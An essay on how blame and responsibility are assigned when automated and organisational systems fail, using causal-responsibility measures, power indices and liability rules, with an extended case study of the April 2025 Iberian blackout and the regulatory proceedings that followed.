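Somebody is usually blamed for an accident, and Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the blame often falls on the closest human operator, even when that person had limited control. In Elish's cases, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

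Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots then raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. At one point the wings met the air at such a steep angle that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The two pilots also moved their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing.

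The official French report described training and the design of the warnings as well as the crew's responses, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. American aviation law makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating an aircraft. Elish points out that this rule has not changed for decades, while automation has taken over more of the flying.

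The Three Mile Island accident followed a similar pattern. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had kept the plant running for weeks with a clogging filter instead of shutting down to fix it.

Soon after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Accident investigators had faulted both the operator and Uber, but only the operator faced criminal charges.

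Elish's counter-example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not have seen that the machine was malfunctioning. Operators therefore seem most likely to be blamed when an accident gets immediate publicity and they had some sign of trouble.

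Elish chose a few famous accidents and relied partly on press coverage, so her article cannot show how often this happens. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites research by Noh in which laypeople spread responsibility across a network of humans and AI. Both findings can be true, because people who consider a case calmly may judge it differently from people who have just seen a video of the crash.

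### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Courts commonly use the "but-for" test, under which an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In a standard counter-example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test even though it was a cause.

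Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test in 2001. They describe a situation with variables, such as whether Billy throws, and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. They count something as a cause if the outcome depends on it, either in the actual situation or after some permitted change to that situation. Much of the later debate is about which changes to permit.

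*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows the analyst to hold facts fixed only as they actually were. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and only Suzy's hits. If the analyst holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Removing Billy's throw changes nothing, because Suzy's rock still hits the bottle.

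Causes also differ in how much they mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), define a party's degree of responsibility as

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make that party decisive. A party that is not a cause gets 0. In an election that ends 11–0, five voters would have to change sides to make the result 6–5, and only then would one more change reverse it. Each voter therefore gets 1/6.

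| Result | k | Degree for each voter in the majority | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| 1,001–0 | 500 | 1/501 | 2.00 |

The last column shows that these numbers are not shares of anything. A court could not simply multiply them by the damages.

The measure also applies to failures to act. Suppose three operators watch a conveyor belt jam and none of them presses a stop button. If one press would have stopped the belt, each operator's failure has a degree of 1. If stopping the belt takes two presses, one operator's press would have made a difference only if another operator had also pressed, so each failure has a degree of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. If a component has a degree of 1 for the system's working, its failure alone would stop the system.

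They define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected before acting. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten rifles equally likely to hold the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court may also ask what someone should have known. A doctor who had never heard of a drug's dangerous side effect gets no blame if judged by his own beliefs, but a great deal if judged by what any competent doctor would have looked up.

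The result depends on the model, as even the thrown rocks show.

| What the model contains | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| Only who throws | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Also whose rock hits the bottle | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but an accurate throw cannot miss if it is the only one | 1/2 | 0 |

Two experts could agree on everything that happened and still give Suzy different scores. In a lawsuit, each side would have reason to prefer the model that helped its case.

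In a causal model, a failure to act can be a cause only if the analyst includes it as a variable. If a model of Three Mile Island includes whether the manufacturer sent its warning, the manufacturer can be a cause. A passing plumber could be one too, if the model included whether he walked in and explained the problem. The plumber is irrelevant because nobody expected him to act, but that expectation comes from laws and job descriptions, not from the equations. Standards set years earlier are easy to overlook for a similar reason. If the layout of the control room appears only as a fixed equation, the people who approved it cannot be among the causes.

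These models also exclude feedback, such as a heater and a room continuously affecting each other, because no variable may affect itself through a chain of others. An analyst can represent feedback by using separate variables for each minute, but the model then grows quickly, and the analyst has to specify how every party would have reacted to every change. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter for moral judgement.

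### Power before anyone votes

Degrees of responsibility are assigned after an event. To measure power beforehand, political scientists often use the Banzhaf index, which counts how often each party could turn a winning coalition into a losing one by leaving.

Suppose three companies own a pipeline. Their votes are 50 for A, 49 for B and 1 for C, and a decision needs 51.

| Winning combination | Votes | Who could make it lose by leaving |
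|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A has three of the five entries in the last column, and B and C have one each, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. C has 1 per cent of the votes but as much power as B, which has 49 per cent, because either can give A the votes it needs.

Parties with equal power before a decision can bear unequal responsibility for its outcome. For example, if A and C approve an unsafe repair while B opposes it, A and C each have a degree of responsibility of 1 and B has none.

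The index is calculated from fixed voting rules, so it leaves out the influence of whoever set them. If the founders had set the quota at 52 instead of 51, C's vote would never matter, and A and B would each have half the power. Whoever chose 51 may have affected the company more than any present shareholder.

The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, while real parties respond to one another. If B and C agree always to vote together, a proposal passes only when both A and the alliance consent. The alliance then has half the power, up from the combined two-fifths that B and C had when they voted separately. The index also leaves out who decides which proposals reach the vote, and whether a repair crew carries out the decision.

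### Why a working controller can look useless

Investigators cannot easily avoid these choices by looking at the data, because good control makes it hard to see whose actions made a difference. Suppose each unit of fuel warms a room by one degree above the outside temperature, and the target is 20 degrees. A perfect thermostat supplies all the heat needed, and a weaker one supplies 90 per cent of it.

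| Outside temperature | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect thermostat: fuel | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Perfect thermostat: room | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Weaker thermostat: fuel | 18 | 13.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Weaker thermostat: room | 18 | 18.5 | 19 | 19.5 |

With the perfect thermostat, fuel use varies but the room's temperature does not, so someone who compared the two would conclude that fuel has no effect. With the weaker thermostat, the room is coolest when the heater burns the most fuel, so a simple statistical analysis would suggest that each unit of fuel cools the room by about 0.11 degrees, although it actually warms the room by one degree.

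The economist Milton Friedman used the thermostat comparison to explain American inflation. According to a passage quoted in *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation*, the US central bank seemed to acquire a good thermostat around 1985. It began adjusting the money supply to offset changes in output and in how quickly people spent money. Prices became steadier, and the money supply stopped looking like a cause of inflation. Capital Gains' *Why Macro Policy is Such a Bad Predictor of Macro Data* applies the same idea to economic policy in general.

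The problem also affects safety. If inspectors spend most of their time at the most dangerous plants, the figures may show more accidents where there are more inspections. A company with a long run of steady results might dismiss the people who produced them.

Steady results alone do not prove good control either, because there may have been nothing to correct. An analyst also needs to know about the disturbances, here the weather. Changing the controller's setting on purpose is better still. If someone sets the perfect thermostat to 22 degrees on randomly chosen days, the room will be two degrees warmer and the heater will use two more units of fuel than on equally cold days at the old setting. Where an experiment would be too dangerous, a day when the heater broke down may provide the same information.

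### What strict liability, named duty-holders and shared liability give up

Lawmakers cannot wait for a perfect theory of causes, so they adopt rules about who has to pay or explain.

Under strict liability, a party has to pay for a harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. International conventions hold the operators of nuclear plants strictly liable and mostly protect their suppliers from claims. Victims do not have to prove who was careless. The operator also has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. For instance, a company would spend £1 million to remove a 10 per cent risk of paying £20 million, because the expected saving is £2 million.

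That reasoning fails if the company owns only £5 million. It cannot lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only £500,000 on average and it will not take it. Compulsory insurance can protect the victims, but it weakens the company's motive for caution unless the insurer checks the company's conduct. Under strict liability, a court does not need to decide whether anyone was at fault, so it has less reason to find out what went wrong. Strict liability also treats a careful company like a careless one, which may be acceptable when awarding compensation but not when sending someone to prison.

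Naming a duty-holder settles in advance who must answer if something goes wrong. Thompson recommends making someone responsible for an organisation's design, because the original designers have often left and the people who know about a defect may lack the power to fix it. He would appoint independent overseers to monitor the organisation's structure and make or recommend changes. If the overseers neglected this task, everyone would know to blame them, even for a disaster with many causes.

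Thompson admits that independence and knowledge conflict, because people learn most about an organisation from colleagues they have known for years. The overseer's powers matter just as much. An overseer who may only recommend repairs can fairly be held responsible for failing to recommend them, but not for managers who ignored the advice. Without suitable powers, the overseer becomes another crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not prevent, as the rule about pilots shows. But an overseer with full powers replaces the judgement of several people with their own, which Braham and van Hees's theorem found necessary for a tidy procedure.

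Shared liability seems fairer, since each party pays for its own part, but it requires someone to measure those parts. *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle* describes this difficulty for medicines that reach rivers through manufacturers, doctors, patients and others. Many contributions are hard to measure, and even perfect measurements would not determine which ones should count.

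In an example from *Being implicated*, many people pour a solvent into a lake because a normally reliable source has told them it is harmless. Adam pours in a little as well, knowing that it is toxic. The fish would have died even without him. If liability is divided by contribution, Adam's share is no larger than that of anyone else who poured in the same amount. If it is divided by fault, he bears all of it. The article concludes that others may fittingly resent his recklessness, but not hold the death of the fish against him.

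Sharing liability can also leave a danger in place. Suppose three companies would each pay a third of a £9 million loss, and any one of them could prevent it for £4 million. A company that acts alone spends £4 million to save £3 million, so none acts unless they agree to split the cost. If one company goes bankrupt after the loss, the victims receive only £6 million. Many legal systems avoid this shortfall by letting victims claim the full amount from any responsible party, but a minor contributor may then have to pay a bankrupt party's share.

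Regulators can avoid working out how control was divided by asking only whether each company broke the rules that apply to it, as in the sanction proceedings after Spain's 2025 blackout. A breach is usually easier to prove, but a company can break a rule without affecting the outcome, or obey every rule and still be the one that could have prevented it.

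## Voltage control and the Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours. Some power plants had apparently missed their targets, while others had followed a rule that made the failure worse.

European law requires an expert panel to investigate any blackout on this scale. The panel for this one had 49 members, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. They included staff of the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the Spanish regulator, CNMC, though experts from Austria and Hungary led the work. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

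### Voltage and reactive power

A grid carries two kinds of power. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does useful work such as lighting a room. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), is energy that flows back and forth many times a second between the electric and magnetic fields of lines, motors and generators. It does no useful work, but it largely determines the voltage. The voltage in an area rises when the equipment there produces more reactive power than it absorbs, and falls when it absorbs more.

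A high-voltage line's electric field constantly produces reactive power, while its magnetic field absorbs more of it as the current rises. A line therefore tends to lower the voltage when it carries a lot of current and raises it when it carries very little. On a sunny spring day, rooftop solar panels supply many homes directly, so long-distance lines carry less current and their voltage tends to rise.

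Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, or by getting power plants to absorb more. They have to do this fairly close to where the voltage is too high, because reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances. Frequency is easier to correct from far away, since it is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid.

### From the first oscillation to the blackout

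In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines within Spain, but this left the lines more lightly loaded and so raised the voltage. This is the kind of side effect that Perrow meant by interactive complexity.

The times in the table come from the expert panel's presentation, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

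| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation, across continental Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise from below 420 kilovolts (kV), on a network with a nominal voltage of 400 kV |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
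| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

The three large losses of generation totalled 2,010 MW in about 21 seconds. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose each time a group of them disconnected, and the higher voltage then disconnected the next group. This loop enlarged the voltage error, which feedback control would normally reduce.

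Losing so much generation also lowered the frequency. Automatic schemes then disconnected customers, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. But CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) says that disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which may have raised the voltage further.

The panel found that these emergency schemes had met their requirements and still could not stop a fast collapse caused by high voltage. According to its simulations, more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe either. (Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency.)

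High voltage brought down Spain's grid, but the country had no voltage violation that day under Europe's official scale for grid incidents. The scale counts high voltage only if it lasts for more than 30 seconds. Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to the part of the panel's report reprinted in a Spanish blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

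### Renewable plants and the fixed power factor

Most of Spain's wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power was always the same proportion of their active power. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant that absorbs reactive power absorbs

Q = P × tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 0.2 × P

where P is its active power in MW and Q its reactive power in Mvar. The table compares such a plant with a hypothetical one that absorbs 1.5 Mvar for every kilovolt above 400.

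| Plant | Absorbs at 410 kV | Absorbs at 420 kV |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed power factor, producing 100 MW | 20 Mvar | 20 Mvar |
| Fixed power factor, producing 50 MW | 10 Mvar | 10 Mvar |
| Voltage control, producing 100 MW | 15 Mvar | 30 Mvar |
| Voltage control, producing 50 MW | 15 Mvar | 30 Mvar |

Suppose the voltage rises from 410 to 420 kV while the plant's output falls from 100 to 50 MW. With a fixed power factor, the plant absorbs 10 Mvar less just when the grid needs it to absorb more. With voltage control, it absorbs 15 Mvar more.

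Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW. If they were all absorbing reactive power at a power factor of 0.98, this reduced absorption by about 100 Mvar before any of the three large losses of generation.

For voltage, these plants were open-loop controllers. This was legal, because a royal decree of 2014 set the power-factor obligations and made taking part in voltage control optional for renewable plants. EPRI (2025), an American electric power research institute, points out that Spain had required plants to be capable of voltage control for many years but had not used that capability. The plants met their specification, as the computer at the English chemical reactor did, but in both cases the specification was unsafe.

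### Conventional plants and their targets

Large conventional plants, such as gas and nuclear stations, had to help control the voltage by matching a reference value for reactive power at least 75 per cent of the time. The panel found that several had not done so.

Even full compliance would have guaranteed little, because a plant could pass by matching its reference value for 18 hours a day while missing it in the six hours around midday, when solar output is highest. The rule also did not specify how fast a plant had to respond to a change in voltage. Several plants seemed to run on the manufacturer's default settings, which did not use the full range that the grid rules allowed for supporting the voltage.

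Missing the target had no economic consequence. Power companies make their money from active power, so their managers had little reason to spend money on better control of reactive power. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this neglect when an agent is paid for only one of several tasks. CNMC could still open proceedings over a breach, but did so only a year after the blackout.

According to pv magazine, Red Eléctrica's operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power that the system needed and the amount that generators were supplying. Like the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, they had the authority to give instructions but lacked an indicator for a critical condition.

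### Shunt reactors and the limits of manual control

Red Eléctrica could also lower the voltage by connecting its own shunt reactors. At 12:32, reactors with about 58 per cent of the total capacity were already connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, and they had too little time to decide which ones to use and switch them on.

Part of the shortfall came from an earlier correction. During the oscillations the voltage had at times been too low, so operators disconnected some reactors. That was reasonable at the time, but the reactors were still disconnected when the voltage rose. Delayed corrections cause the same problem in a simple control loop.

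The last of the three large generation losses came 78 seconds after the voltage began to rise. Bainbridge advised providing a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, and the panel likewise recommends automatic control of the reactors.

People did much better during the restoration, when they had more time. Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) reports that the company's staff carried out more than 7,000 remote switching operations to restore the grid. They finished at about four the next morning, although attempts to restart several regions from their own power stations failed. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, October 2026) reports that the CNMC considered the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever tested the whole procedure. Some of the plants in the restoration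 plan were unavailable when operators needed them.

### Voltage limits and early disconnections

In Portugal, the upper limit for the 400 kV network was 420 kV. Spain's rules also gave 420 kV as the top of the normal range, but they allowed up to 435 kV "eventualmente" (occasionally). CNMC says no rule has ever defined how often that is.

Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. An operator could therefore let the voltage reach 435 kV without breaking the rules, even though some plants were then entitled to disconnect. Leveson would call the operator's voltage limit a badly chosen constraint, because a controller could satisfy it and still have no margin.

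Spain's industrial safety rules also contradict its electricity rules. The safety rules require equipment on a 400 kV network to withstand 420 kV indefinitely and treat anything higher as an overvoltage, but the electricity rules require newer plants to keep running indefinitely at 435 kV. The two sets of rules come from different ministries.

Many plants disconnected earlier than they should have. Some had protection set to disconnect them at a lower voltage than required, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections while the transmission network was within its limits.

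The voltage at a plant can differ from the voltage on the main network, particularly where several plants share a long private line. Spain has many such lines, and CNMC says European rules did not anticipate them. The standard approval procedure for a new plant on a shared line lets the owner demonstrate the plant's reactive power at its own terminals, which may be far from the grid.

Rooftop solar panels were even harder to supervise. CNMC cites an estimate that generators smaller than 1 MW lost a combined 317 MW in the minutes before the collapse. Grid operators could not see this happening because they receive no live data from most of these generators.

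### Faults in equipment, supervision and rules

The weaknesses differ in kind and in who could have corrected them.

| Weakness | Kind | Who could have changed it | The panel's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators switched the reactors by hand | Technical | Red Eléctrica | Automatic switching |
| Emergency schemes responded to frequency, not voltage | Technical | Grid operators and authorities | Schemes that detect fast changes in voltage |
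| Plants disconnected too early | Technical, with poor supervision | Plant owners and grid operators | Checks on protection settings |
| Operators could not see the shortfall in reactive power | Supervision | Red Eléctrica | A real-time view of the available margin |
| Conventional plants missed their targets | Incentives | Plant owners and CNMC | Payments and penalties |
| Renewable plants ignored voltage | Rules | Government and CNMC | Voltage control wherever possible |
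| Spain allowed up to 435 kV | Rules | Government and CNMC | A strict limit of 420 kV |

Most of the technical weaknesses involved equipment that worked as its owners had set it up, so a search for broken parts would have found little. The weaknesses also made one another worse. Manually switched reactors are adequate if power plants correct fast voltage changes themselves, and plants without voltage control are less of a problem if the reactors switch automatically. Red Eléctrica controlled the reactors, but the government and CNMC determined how much it had to depend on them.

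CNMC acknowledges that the energy and industry ministries, the grid operator and CNMC itself all help make the rules, and that nobody has clearly established who may change some of them. It also suggests that companies can use very detailed rules as a pretext for not fully meeting their general legal duties. A plant manager who has matched the reference value 75 per cent of the time may feel no need to ask whether the plant is helping the grid.

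### The revision of Operating Procedure 7.4

Spain's main rules on voltage control are in Operating Procedure 7.4. The version in force during the blackout dated from 2000, when large conventional plants dominated the grid. Red Eléctrica proposed a revision in July 2021. CNMC first wanted to study several questions, including whether European law required a market for voltage control, and ran pilot projects to help answer them. It approved the new procedure in June 2025, nearly four years after the proposal and after the blackout had occurred.

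Under the new procedure, renewable plants can volunteer to follow targets that Red Eléctrica sends them in real time, while those that don't volunteer keep their old power-factor obligations. According to Red Eléctrica, plants with a capacity of 12.5 gigawatts (GW) had joined by April 2026, but only 4.5 GW of that came from renewable, cogeneration and waste plants. CNMC reports that 28 GW of newer plants of these types could join without further investment, so at most about a sixth of that capacity had joined. CNMC suggests considering whether to make the service compulsory.

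Voltage problems continued after the procedure's approval. In September 2025, Red Eléctrica told CNMC about sudden changes in voltage that stayed within the limits but could still disconnect plants. It attributed them partly to solar and wind plants that can change their output within seconds, and partly to electricity trading in quarter-hour periods, which gives plants more occasions to do so. Many plants now have to change their output gradually. CNMC postponed a proposal for stricter checks on voltage control after companies objected to its cost and technical difficulty.

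The existing checks sample a plant's reactive power every five minutes. They had about a 7 per cent chance of taking a sample during the 21 seconds in which the three large losses occurred. CNMC wants more frequent samples because five-minute sampling can miss a plant's response to a rapid change.

Red Eléctrica's incentives may conflict. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 CNMC cut the company's performance payment for 2025 by 84 per cent because of forecasting errors and a steep rise in the use of gas plants to stabilise the grid. The cut was not a fine for the blackout. But running more gas plants is one way to prevent another blackout, so the payment may discourage the operator from taking precautions that customers would want.

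### Opposing accounts of who was responsible

The panel did not assign liability, which it left to the national authorities. It found no single root cause.

In June 2025, an official Spanish inquiry blamed both errors at conventional power plants and "bad planning" by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, according to Carbon Brief. It found that one of the ten conventional plants scheduled to control voltage had become unavailable the evening before the blackout, and that Red Eléctrica had not replaced it.

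Red Eléctrica denies that it was at fault. In its report on the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) said it had scheduled enough plants to control the voltage. A year after the blackout, it said the official reports showed that it "did not fail". It blames an oscillation that began at a plant in Badajoz, the incorrect disconnections, the loss of rooftop solar and the conventional plants that missed their targets. It also cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which those conventional plants prevented the blackout by absorbing more reactive power.

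The power companies reply that controlling the voltage of the whole grid is the operator's job. Their association, Aelec, argues that Red Eléctrica scheduled too few conventional plants for the day of the blackout. Companies that CNMC consulted about unstable voltage also mentioned how the operator switches lines and reactors in and out, as well as abrupt changes in cross-border trade and in some large consumers' demand.

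Both sides could be right about the number of plants. The plants Red Eléctrica scheduled may have been enough only if they all met their targets. The dispute is then about what the operator should have expected. CNMC has found signs that some breaches lasted for long periods. Red Eléctrica had good reason to schedule more plants if it knew or should have known about these breaches. If it had no practical way of knowing, its plan is easier to defend, but it would have to explain why it had no better way to monitor the plants.

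The simulations are good evidence that the conventional plants' shortfall was a cause of the blackout, but they do not rule out contributions from other parties. The panel concluded that larger margins of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and those margins could also have come from reactors or renewable plants. If any one of these sources would have been enough, failing to use it gets the full score of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, and several parties can have that score at once. Red Eléctrica's claim that the official reports exonerate it is therefore too strong, especially since the panel expressly avoided assigning responsibility in its report.

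### The CNMC proceedings

CNMC opened its first proceedings on 17 April 2026, against Red Eléctrica and the power companies Endesa, Iberdrola, Naturgy and Repsol. A week later it opened 15 more, as Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout* reports. Eleven were against Endesa, for different plants, and all 15 concerned conduct on other days or over other periods. CNMC added renewable companies in May. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported about fifty proceedings by October, and said that CNMC expected to close them in March 2027 and would leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

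The proceedings concern breaches of the rules. CNMC (2026) stressed that they do not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies, because it had many causes. Newspapers have not always distinguished breaking the rules from causing the blackout. *El Español*, for example, ran a headline saying that CNMC saw Red Eléctrica as responsible for the blackout.

Red Eléctrica allegedly failed in its duties as system operator, to the detriment of the system or its users. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that CNMC classed only three cases as very serious, including this one and one against Iberdrola.

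By 3 December 2026, CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines and was preparing to send them to the companies. The fines are for minor infractions, which carry a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Companies can contest the allegations and submit evidence before CNMC decides. The fines would give companies a financial reason to meet their obligations, but more than a year and a half after the blackout.

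During its investigation, CNMC had trouble finding out whom to hold responsible in some cases because it struggled to identify the legal owners of some of the private lines that connect several plants to the grid. The owners of such plants must have an agreement about the line before they can get a permit, but the law does not specify what the agreement must contain. In June 2025 the government issued a decree that would have made these owners jointly liable for incidents, but parliament did not ratify it.

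Fines cannot address plants' use of a fixed power factor, because the plants were obeying a government decree. Responsibility for that decree is political, and CNMC has no power to penalise a minister for leaving a rule in force too long.
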